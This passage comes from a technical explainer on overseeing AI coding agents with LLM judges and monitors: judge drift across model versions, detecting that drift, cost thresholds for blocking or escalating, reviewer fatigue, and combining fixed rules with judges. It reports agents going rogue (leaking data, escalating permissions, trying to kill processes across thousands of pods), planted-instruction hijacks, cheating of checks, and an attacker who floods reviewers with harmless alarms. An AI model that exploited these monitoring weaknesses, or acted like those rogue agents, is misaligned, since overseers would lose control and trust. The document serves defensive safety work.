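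| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be plausibly due to chance. Their direction was unpredictable even within one product line, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. Sunkavalli accessed every model through Amazon's cloud service, so part of each shift may come from how the service ran the model. An operator who uses a hosted judge is exposed to changes in both the model and the service.

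A judge's correlation with human scores, which is often used to choose judges, does not measure how severe the judge is. All twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

A school that switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if its students' writing had not changed. An agent's drift score can shift in the same way if it uses a judge's grades. With the CUSUM settings described earlier (k = 0.5 and h = 5), a fall of 0.74 standard deviations adds about 0.24 to the running total at each check, so the alarm would come after about 21 daily checks. By then, the operator might not connect it with a model update three weeks earlier. A switch to a more lenient judge raises the grades and can hide a real decline in the agent's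 work.

### The same papers under a newer reviewer

When a judge's score leads to a yes/no decision, a shift in severity can reverse a large share of the decisions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided which to accept. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance. In a preregistered test on randomly drawn papers, the later versions accepted far fewer:

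| Change of model | Papers | Accepted by earlier version | Accepted by later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% |

The share of papers accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points, and no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Random error cannot explain this. In a separate sample of 22 to 24 papers, running the same version twice changed the decision on at most five papers, while switching versions changed it on 15 for Opus and 17 for Gemini.

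Human reviewers across the whole conference gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of their initial reviews, so the earlier models were probably too lenient and the later ones too strict.

Guo also tried to set the standard in the prompt by telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted and only the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4. With this prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of papers in the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. An instruction tuned on one version may therefore do little on the next, or even make its judgments worse.

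Opus changed mostly in severity, but its ranking of papers also changed. The two versions' percentile ranks for 57 further papers correlated at 0.73, whereas two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 and 0.94.

The later versions also wrote different reviews. Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews and asked both versions to rate the remaining text. The later version's text alone lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Guo also had the Opus reviews rewritten in neutral language. The rewritten Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses on 30 papers and found more than 80% of each version's list supported by the text. Opus 5.5 was therefore stricter partly because it found more real faults. A judge of commands could also become stricter by noticing more risks in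 each command.

### One judge that stopped distinguishing

Hosted models leave some doubt about what changed. Zhang and Yang avoided this by running open models from fixed files. They preregistered their tests and had an older and a newer version of three models score the same research proposals, which they based on conference submissions. The table gives the results for the main pool of proposals:

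| Change of model | Average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% that changed | Excess over re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Newer versions did not consistently become stricter or more lenient, so an operator cannot assume that a newer judge will be stricter. The average score can also hide a more important change. Gemma's average barely moved between versions, but its choice of the best proposals changed much more than when the same version was re-run. This was probably an improvement, because the gap between its scores for known good and known flawed proposals nearly quadrupled.

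Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. This is better evidence that the judge had stopped working than the 59% turnover in its top group, because two runs of the same version already differed on about 45% of that group.

Reading its explanations would not have revealed the fault, because the model still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the good ones. It failed when it had to turn its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. In a test on code reviews, the model distinguished normally between good and bad work. An operator therefore has to test a judge with the prompt and the kind of case it will handle in use.

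### From essays to commands

The judges in these studies scored essays, papers and research proposals, and none of them blocked an agent's actions, so the size of the shifts doesn't apply to judges that do. A blocking judge's verdicts may be steadier because it applies a written policy, whereas deciding whether a paper is good enough for a conference is partly a matter of taste. But a blocking judge is also a language model, and a new model can weigh the same evidence differently under the same policy.

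When harmful actions are rare, small shifts in a judge's behaviour can matter much more than they would in essay grading. In the earlier example with one unacceptable action in a thousand, 17% of the blocks by Claude Code's judge were correct. If an update doubled its false-block rate to 0.8%, only 9% would be correct. The closest evidence from agents is Yang and colleagues' experiment with a stronger model in Claude Code. False blocks multiplied because the new model refused to carry out the second stage of the review.

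A judge's behaviour can drift when its prompt changes, even if the model stays the same. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program with new instructions for its reviewer. According to a blog article, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, the reviewer then mistook ordinary uploads to private repositories for data theft, and routine credential-replacement scripts for attempts to steal credentials. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later in version 0.144.2.

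The article quotes OpenAI's release note, which gives "a prompting regression" as the reason. The note supports the account of a faulty prompt and a quick reversal, but it doesn't mention false blocks. The evidence for false blocks is weak, because the article gives no error rate and the user complaints it lists appear to concern a separate filter for cybersecurity risks.

If the article is right, a short test before release would probably have caught the problem. Replaying 30 ordinary uploads would have produced at least one false block 96% of the time if the new prompt had blocked one in ten.

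### Finding out which one changed

When a judge's scores for an agent fall, either the agent or the judge may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases that people have already labelled. The method has four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor. The operator records the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
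2. During live use, the judge scores a sample of new work, and a running test looks for a drop in quality.
3. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again, and a second running test looks for a change in the gap.
4. The operator compares the two tests.

A change in the agent cannot affect the second test, because the anchors and their labels stay the same. If the gap changes, the judge must have changed.

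Both tests run continuously, so they need protection against the false alarms that build up over repeated checks. Li shows that a standard significance test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, repeated after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing changed.

Li instead uses e-processes, which measure the evidence against the claim that nothing has changed. An e-process starts at 1, and each new result multiplies it by a factor. The factor averages 1 or less if nothing has changed, but the e-process tends to grow if something has.

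The operator chooses a probability α and raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the judge has not changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however long the test runs and however often the operator checks. If that chance were more than 5% for a threshold of 20, an operator who stopped on reaching 20 would end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible if the bets start with 1 and make no profit on average. CUSUM gives no such guarantee, because it eventually raises a false alarm.

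For the anchor test, the factor that detects a rising score is:

factor = 1 + λ × (gap now − average gap at the start)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which must be set before the new result arrives. A second e-process with the sign reversed detects a falling score.

### A worked example

Suppose the anchors are borderline commands that people have labelled acceptable, and the judge blocked 10% of them at the start. The gap is 1 if the judge blocks an anchor and 0 if the judge allows it. With λ = 2, blocking an anchor multiplies the e-process by 1 + 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.8, and correctly allowing one multiplies it by 1 + 2 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.8. The average factor for an unchanged judge is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

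After an update, the anchor checks might go like this:

| Check | Verdict on the anchor | Factor | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Block | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Allow | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | Block | 2.8 | 5.02 |
| 5 | Block | 2.8 | 14.05 |
| 6 | Allow | 0.8 | 11.24 |
| 7 | Block | 2.8 | 31.47 (alarm) |

The judge has blocked four of seven anchors, when it would normally block fewer than one. If the live test has also raised an alarm, the operator should suspect the judge before the agent.

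Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the judge now blocks 30% of the anchors, the e-process takes roughly 20 checks to reach the threshold. If it blocks 15%, a bet of λ = 2 is too large, so the e-process tends to shrink. With λ = 0.5 it grows, but takes about 250 checks to reach the threshold.

A long quiet period can also delay detection, because an e-process does not reset as CUSUM does. After 100 normal checks at λ = 2, with ten blocks and 90 passes, the e-process in the example would have fallen to about 0.00006. Li reduces this loss by setting each bet from past results, so bets stay small while there is no evidence of change.

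### When both tests raise an alarm

A stricter judge lowers the scores of live work as well as the scores of anchors, so it can set off both tests, and the live test may come first. Li therefore waits for a fixed number of further live items, the guard window, before blaming the agent:

| Live test | Anchor test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change detected |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of the guard window | The agent changed |
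| No alarm | Alarm | The judge changed |
| Alarm | Alarm before the end of the guard window | The judge changed |

In the last row, the agent may have changed as well. The verdict means the operator can't trust the live alarm until someone has checked and corrected the judge.

Li tested the method on ratings of AI assistants' replies and of summaries. In one simulation, the judge suddenly became harsher. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five live items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on assistant replies. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the live test was much faster than the anchor test.

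Li also tested a more realistic change by giving the judge a stricter prompt. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed a change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in all 120 on summaries. The product had also become worse in half of these runs.

When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the anchor test detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but attribution was easy here because the live test checked only for falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. Detection on assistant replies took a median of 498 live items, or about 100 anchor checks. A judge that blocks harmful actions could allow many of them in that time, so this kind of monitoring can't replace testing the new model before the switch.

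### Anchors that age or do not fit

The labels on an anchor set can become outdated. If an anchor were still labelled "unacceptable" because of Claude Code's March ban on uploading straight to the main branch, a judge that correctly followed the current, looser policy would appear to have drifted. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors against the current standard. The operator must then measure the starting gap again.

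Anchors may also differ from live traffic. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on the main pool. Li's anchor test also combines all topics, so it is less likely to detect a change in only one. For example, if a new judge were more lenient only about database commands, scores on a set of mostly Git commands would barely change.

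For an agent, each anchor has to include everything the judge received at the time, such as the user's messages and the earlier tool calls. Even then, replaying saved anchors will not reveal a fault in how the product collects this evidence. If an update accidentally stopped passing the user's messages to the judge, live verdicts would change while verdicts on the saved anchors stayed the same. Someone using Li's method would then wrongly conclude that the agent had changed. They would reach the same conclusion if users began to send harder tasks, because the live test detects a fall in quality whatever the cause.

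### Pinning a version and re-fitting the threshold

An operator can prevent many unannounced changes by pinning the judge, which means requesting a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. The operator also needs to pin the prompt and the software around the model. When Guo replaced Claude Code's built-in instructions with a single line, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate on the smaller sample fell from 82% to 57%.

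Pinning a judge's model version only postpones the problem, because providers retire old versions. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the essay study. An operator who waits until its pinned version is retired may have to switch judges without time to test the new one.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a switch. It runs both versions on the same labelled anchors, more than once, and asks three questions in order:

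| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost its distinctions? | More than half the scores have the same value, or known good and bad cases score almost alike | Do not use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Score the cases again with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has severity changed? | More than 10% of cases cross the threshold | Re-fit the threshold |

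They set these limits after seeing much of their data, but then applied them unchanged to a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, 12.5% of proposals crossed the threshold, enough to require a new threshold under the check. On the larger pool, 33% crossed it, so the check had correctly detected a problem but greatly understated its size. Re-fitting reduced that share to 19%.

The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest change that matters. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Testing a blocking judge that rarely makes mistakes takes far more anchors. An operator would have to replay about 2,000 routine acceptable actions to have an 80% chance of noticing that false blocks had doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, even if every changed verdict went in the same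 direction. Borderline cases reveal a change with fewer replays, but they don't show the false-block rate in everyday use.

Re-fitting a threshold means choosing a new cut-off using labelled cases that the new judge has scored. In Sunkavalli's study, one judge was so severe that, with a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays, going by the human scores. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. The correction removed most of the bias but did not make the judge good at telling passing essays from failing ones.

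Guo tested a shortcut that needs no new labels, in which each version accepts the top 30% of papers in its own ranking. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers instead of 32, but their decisions came no closer to the human reviewers' ratings. The shortcut suits a conference with a fixed number of places, but a blocking judge that always stopped the riskiest 1% of actions would block harmless work on a quiet day and let harmful actions through during an attack.

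For a yes/no judge, re-fitting means adjusting the instructions and retesting them on each new version. If the judge's scores also feed a drift score, the new judge should regrade the baseline sessions before the comparison resumes.

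## Choosing an intervention that the signal can support

In March 2026, Anthropic published a false-block rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83% for auto mode. As in the earlier calculation, about 17% of the blocks from a judge with these error rates are correct if one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 2% are correct. Telling the agent to find another way may be sensible in both cases, because a wrong block then does little harm. Waking an engineer is hard to justify in the second case, where about 49 of every 50 calls would be false alarms.

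False blocks also add up over a session. If errors are independent, an operator who ended each session at the first block would cut short 33% of harmless sessions with 100 actions and 87% of those with 500.

In practice, false blocks tend to cluster, for example when the judge's settings don't list a storage server as trusted. If the average stayed at 0.4 false blocks per 100 actions but the blocks came in groups of four, only about 10% of sessions would contain any. Most users would notice nothing, but a few would lose almost every session until somebody corrected the settings.

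### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a flagged action is harmful. Intervening against a harmless action costs C_false, and letting a harmful one through costs C_miss. The expected costs are:

intervening: (1 − p) × C_false

doing nothing: p × C_miss

Intervening is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Solving for p gives:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

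For a judge that only answers "allow" or "block", p is the precision of its blocks. Suppose missing a harmful action is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary retry, and an unnecessary call to a person is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary retry. A retry is then justified when p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%, and a call to a person when p is above 20/220, or about 9%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the judge's precision is 17%, which justifies either response, but if one in 10,000 is harmful, its precision falls to 2%, which justifies only the retry.

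The table extends this to other responses, using illustrative costs. When this judge blocks an action, the odds that the action is dangerous are multiplied by 0.83/0.004, or about 208. This factor and the costs determine the lowest base rate at which each response is worthwhile.

| Response to a block or alarm | Cost if it was false | Worth it above | Lowest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a log entry | 0.01 | 0.005% | 1 in 4 million |
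| Warn the agent | 0.1 | 0.05% | 1 in 400,000 |
| Refuse the action and let the agent retry | 1 | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Roll back recent work | 10 | 4.8% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Ask a person | 20 | 9% | 1 in 2,000 |
| End the session | 100 | 33% | 1 in 400 |

Ending a session does almost no harm if the agent is stuck in a loop, as some of Dubey's agents were, but it does a lot if the agent is nine hours into a ten-hour task.

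The rule also assumes that the response prevents the harm. If it does so only a fraction e of the time, the threshold becomes:

p > C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss)

A log entry doesn't prevent harm by itself. If one entry in a hundred led somebody to undo the harm in time, the threshold for logging would be 0.5%, the same as for a retry. Many logs may prevent even less harm. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, only 20% of developers logged or audited the agents' actions.

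### Interventions that break working runs

Even a warning can disrupt an agent's work. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small "critic" model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. It predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or let the action run and added a warning. The system could intervene at most three times per run.

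The table shows three of the nine combinations of agent and test. HotPotQA asks questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks.

| Agent and test | Success with no intervention | With rollback | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |

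MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on HotPotQA under every version of the intervention. The critic disrupted about seven successful runs for every failing run it rescued. A larger critic did not predict failure better. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions would raise success by only four to eight points.

They explain the results with a rule that resembles the cost rule. Let p now be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it breaks:

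change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when p is above d / (r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen's failure rate p was 89%, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, and intervening helped, though few operators would deploy an agent that fails so often.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot like this before switching on any automatic intervention. The pilot is inexpensive, but when nine runs in ten fail, the estimate of d is based on very few successes.

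Dubey's rollbacks, by contrast, rescued 25 runs and broke none. The main reasons are probably that Dubey's fixed checks never flagged a correct run and that they showed the agent which check had failed, while the critic could only predict that failure was likely.

The formula treats a broken run as being as bad as a failed one, which suits ordinary mistakes but not dangerous actions. If each failure caused harm worth 200 lost tasks, the threshold would be d / (d + 200r). With the ALFWorld rates, the threshold falls from 82% to 2.3%. An intervention may therefore be worth using to stop an agent from deleting a database, even if it is a poor way to raise the agent's success rate.

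### Harm that cannot be undone

Operators usually try to improve the signal, but they can also reduce the harm done by a miss. Suppose the shared server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, and this lowers the harm of a wrong deletion from 200 to 5. Asking a person is then worthwhile only if the deletion is at least 80% likely to be wrong, and a retry only if it is more than 17% likely to be wrong. The judge's blocks, at 17% precision, would barely be worth making.

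The reverse applies to irreparable harm. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

If a miss costs 200,000 instead of 200, the threshold for asking a person falls to 0.01%. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the judge misses 17% of dangerous actions, an action it allows still has a 0.017% chance of being dangerous. That is above the threshold, so an attentive person should check the action anyway. This supports Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, whatever the judge decides.

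Some systems make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) saves a snapshot before running each command in a sandbox. It records the command's requests to the operating system, condenses them into a short report of the effects, and gives the report to a judge. If the judge blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The judge can then see that a script deleted 400 files, even if this wasn't obvious from the script's text.

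The same paper describes YoloFS, which lets an agent work on a staging copy of the file system. A person reviews the accumulated changes before they become permanent, so one decision replaces many prompts.

Neither method can undo an email or a payment once it has left the sandbox, and a local snapshot cannot reverse a deletion on a shared server. Actions like these still need a check before they run.

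### Reviewers who stop reading

The 9% threshold for asking a person assumed that the person always recognises a harmful action. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. With e at 17%, the threshold rises to 20 / (20 + 34), or 37%. At 5%, it rises to 67%. Blocks with a precision of 17% fall below both thresholds, so they would not justify asking such a reviewer.

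Those testers saw a stream of mostly harmless prompts with nothing to mark the dangerous one. Someone who receives two alarms a week, each with a reason, would probably read them more carefully, so each alarm is likely to be more useful when there are fewer of them. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, the judge in the opening example would wrongly block about 400 of them. Reading all 400 at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours.

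*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each question using some of it. In its model of a reviewer who tires, asking more often helps at first and then does harm. An attacker could exploit this by setting off many harmless alarms before the action that matters. Both results come from a model, and Turan presents them as reasons to run an experiment with people.

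Watching an agent work does not seem to make up for careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch an agent's output, ready to interrupt, review its approval requests less closely. The study suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting, then carry out low-risk actions automatically and ask for approval for risky ones. It also found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. If a team leaves this to individual habit, one member may approve every deletion by hand while another lets an agent delete freely on the same server.

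### Whether the alarm comes in time

The calculations so far assume that an alarm comes before the harm. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. An agent counts as rogue if it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by leaking data or giving itself more permissions. Language models wrote the test sessions from 127 patterns of real incidents, and each rogue session has a label marking its first harmful step.

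A detector examined each proposed action without seeing later ones, and only its first alarm counted. The early-intervention rate is the share of detected rogue sessions in which that alarm came at the first harmful step or within the next three. An alarm before the first harmful step earned no credit, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early-intervention rate |
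|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| Patterns first, judge for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The patterns' recall was nearly as high as the judge's, but their timing was no better than chance, since alarms at random steps would have had an early-intervention rate of 24%. On average, the patterns raised the alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

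The judge's 89% excludes the sessions it missed. After multiplying by recall, the share of all rogue sessions it caught in time is about 85%. Even that may be too high, because allowing three more steps is too many if the first one wipes a database. The judge usually raised the alarm at the exact step, but in a larger test its early-intervention rate fell from 59% to 34% when the window shrank from three steps to one.

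Its timing was also weaker for some of the harms that are hardest to reverse. The rate was 100% for destructive actions but 78% for data leaks, and a leaked password can't be made secret again. These differences are uncertain because there were only about 18 rogue sessions of each kind.

Half the sessions in the main test were rogue. Felicia and colleagues therefore recalculated precision for a rogue rate of 8.1%, which they consider realistic:

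0.081 × 0.954 / (0.081 × 0.954 + 0.919 × 0.056) = 0.60

They defend 8.1% as a conservative estimate of the share of rogue sessions by citing higher failure rates elsewhere, but some of those rates come from tests designed to provoke failures. If 1% of sessions are rogue, the judge's precision falls to about 0.15, and at 0.1% it falls to about 0.02. With the costs in the earlier table, a flag from the same judge could justify ending the session if 8.1% of sessions are rogue, calling an attentive person at 1%, and only a retry at 0.1%.

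The false-positive rate is just as uncertain. On a larger set of 1,278 sessions, the same judge wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless ones and caught only 62% of rogue ones. At a rogue rate of 8.1%, its precision would then be 13%, not 60%. Felicia and colleagues say the harmless sessions in the larger set were artificially hard for the judge, because they came from the same templates as the development data. An operator cannot know in advance which set is closer to its own traffic.

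A more cautious model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a false-positive rate of 0.9% and a recall of 88%. At a rogue rate of 1%, its precision would be about 50%. But the false-positive rate is based on one false alarm in 108 harmless sessions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5%. Precision could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 84%, a range too wide to show whether an alarm should end the session or only prompt the system to ask a person.

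### Fixed rules first, a judge for the rest

If either of two checks can stop an action, the pair catches more harm but raises more false alarms than one check alone. If both must flag the action to stop it, as in the two stages of Claude Code's judge, there are fewer false alarms but more misses.

*AgentTrust* (2026) tests the first arrangement. It checks commands against about 170 fixed rules in roughly two milliseconds, then sends everything the rules don't block to a judge and applies the stricter of the two verdicts. In a second paper of the same name, Chenglin Yang (2026) lets the judge make a verdict stricter only if the judge's stated confidence is high enough. The table gives results for the same 630 commands. Harmless commands that drew only a warning count as false positives, and dangerous commands that drew at most a warning count as misses.

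| Arrangement | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Rules, then judge, stricter verdict wins | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Rules, then judge, only if the judge is confident | 2.1% | 0.9% |

(The first paper gives 6.4% for the misses of the rules alone, because it ran them slightly differently.)

The confident judge removed most of the misses without adding false positives. Some of the improvement over the earlier version may come from a change of model rather than the confidence threshold, since the first paper used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the best result in the second used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chenglin Yang set the thresholds by hand and reports the best-performing combination for each test set, so a new deployment may do somewhat worse.

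The rules and the judge made largely different mistakes. The rules alone missed 6.1% of the dangerous commands in this set, and Sonnet alone missed 7.8%. If those misses were independent, the two together would miss about 0.5%. They missed 0.9%, which is fairly close. Rules can catch a command by its exact text even when it looks routine to the model, and the model can flag an odd destination that no rule lists.

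The rules did much worse on a third set of 189 unfamiliar commands, many of which looked just like harmless ones. They flagged 22.4% of harmless commands and missed 52.9% of dangerous ones, while Sonnet alone flagged no harmless commands and missed 2.3% of dangerous ones. Putting the rules first made the results worse because the judge could not undo their false positives. An operator should therefore test fixed rules on its own traffic before giving them priority over a judge.

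More rules would not have solved this. Chenglin Yang wrote an extra set for cloud services, and accuracy on cloud permissions and secrets rose from 40% to 70%. Accuracy on database commands stayed at 29%, while a judge reached 86% on them. An engineer reading a password to fix a fault may type the same command as a thief reading it to break in. The text of the branch deletion is also the same whether or not the user meant the server.

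StepShield's combination of patterns and judge did worse than the judge alone on every measure of accuracy because it relied too much on weak patterns. The patterns settled about three quarters of the steps without consulting the judge, which cut the cost by about three quarters but kept most of the patterns' false alarms.

AgentTrust limits the damage from errors with four verdicts: allow, warn, review and block. It issues a warning about a doubtful action or sends it to a person, and blocks an action outright only when confidence is high. This follows the rule that less disruptive responses need less certainty. Chenglin Yang reports that AgentTrust blocked no harmless action outright in any test, including a simulation with 45,000 actions. But the simulation replayed recorded verdicts, and the three test sets contain only about 380 different harmless actions. With no errors in 380 cases,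 the true false-block rate could still be as high as 0.8%, twice the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code.

### Letting drift choose what the judge reads

A drift score rarely justifies stopping an agent by itself, but it can decide which finished sessions deserve a judge's time. Suppose 1% of sessions are rogue. A cheap detector with the error rates of Abbasi and colleagues' combined detector (77.1% recall and 19.2% false positives) would flag about 198 of every 1,000 sessions. A judge with StepShield's error rates then reads only those:

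| Arrangement | Sessions the judge reads | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 1,000 | 95% | 15% |
| Judge reads flagged sessions, independent errors | 198 | 74% | 41% |
| Judge reads flagged sessions, same false alarms | 198 | 74% | 12% |

The 1.1% in the second row is the product of the two false-positive rates, which is correct only if the detector and the judge make unrelated mistakes. The last row assumes that every harmless session the judge would misclassify as rogue also has a high drift score. The detector then removes none of the judge's false alarms, and precision is lower than for the judge alone because some rogue sessions never reach the judge. Actual precision should fall between 12% and 41%, and an operator can find out where by running the judge on a labelled sample of sessions that the detector did and did not flag.

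The two signals are likely to overlap somewhat because both are based on the same tool calls. An engineer who migrates a database for the first time produces a session that is unusual for the agent and looks dangerous to a judge. Both alarms then have the same cause, so the second adds little evidence.

Treating two alarms as independent when they are not can lead to too severe an intervention. Suppose 17% of the actions a judge blocks are harmful, and a drift alarm is four times as likely on a harmful action as on a harmless one. If the alarms are independent, a drift alarm on a blocked action raises the probability of harm to 45%, which is enough to justify ending the session, according to the earlier table. If every action the judge blocks also triggers the drift alarm, the probability stays at 17%, which is too low.

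A second signal adds more if it uses different evidence. For example, Claude Code checks Git for unsaved work before some destructive commands, and *Shall We Approve?* observes what a command does. By contrast, the judges that Yang and colleagues tested approved most out-of-scope actions under the original requests. A second judge reading the same requests would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

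Selecting sessions by drift also means that the judge never reads those of an agent that has always deleted shared branches, because that agent never drifts. Adding a random sample of unflagged sessions reaches such cases only slowly. In the example, about two of the 802 unflagged sessions are rogue. If the judge also read 40 of the 802 at random each day, a rogue one would turn up about every nine days. The sample is still useful because it shows how many rogue sessions the drift score misses.

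### Who should have the last word

Researchers and developers disagree about how much authority a judge should have. Wahi argues for treating it as an adviser. In Wahi's system, one model proposes edits to an agent's instructions and another judges them, but fixed checks can also reject an edit, and the judge cannot overrule them.

Over roughly 50 rounds of edits, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had already passed the judge but made the agent worse once in use, in one case cutting its success rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. At least five of the others failed before reaching the judge, so they don't show whether the judge would have caught the problem.

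The six failures support Wahi's view that a judge's approval is weak evidence of what a change will do. But the system caught them by applying each edit, rerunning the tests and undoing the edit. This works for a set of instructions but would not work for a payment, which an operator cannot make first and assess afterwards.

Fixed checks can be wrong too. Two of the 13 rejections occurred because the instructions for the model that wrote the edits allowed more examples than the check accepted. In an early version, an edit replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the judge's answers, so it silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5 every time. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ones, and an automatic comparison selected the broken version as the best.

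Wahi's evidence concerns edits to prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison made a similar case about live agents when auto mode launched. He objected that protections based on AI are unpredictable by nature, and preferred a sandbox that restricts what an agent can reach. He also noted that the default exceptions let an agent install a project's listed packages, so the judge could let a compromised package through.

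The opposing argument is that people often approve dangerous commands or skip review entirely. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the judge blocked most of the dangerous commands, while the testers approved most of them. Also, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the alternative to an imperfect judge in those sessions was no check at all.

Outside testing also helped improve the judge. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen auto mode. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

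Another of Anthropic's results is weak evidence that the judge stops attacks. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded under auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without permission checks, so the models themselves resisted almost every attack. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 distinct scenarios, each repeated ten times.

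By August 2026, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still objected that it let through 11% of dangerous commands, and wanted more independent evidence on planted instructions. His main conclusion was that agents should not have access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Fixed checks did better when somebody could define a correct result in advance. Dubey's two checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms, and Kezendirane's rules caught every form of cheating they described. Fixed checks failed when the danger depended on meaning or on something nobody had anticipated, as with AgentTrust's database commands and the new form of cheating that Kezendirane's rules missed entirely. Anthropic's study is good evidence for preferring an LLM judge to a person who approves by habit, but it provides little evidence about how a judge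 compares with an engineer who knows the system and reads one important request carefully.

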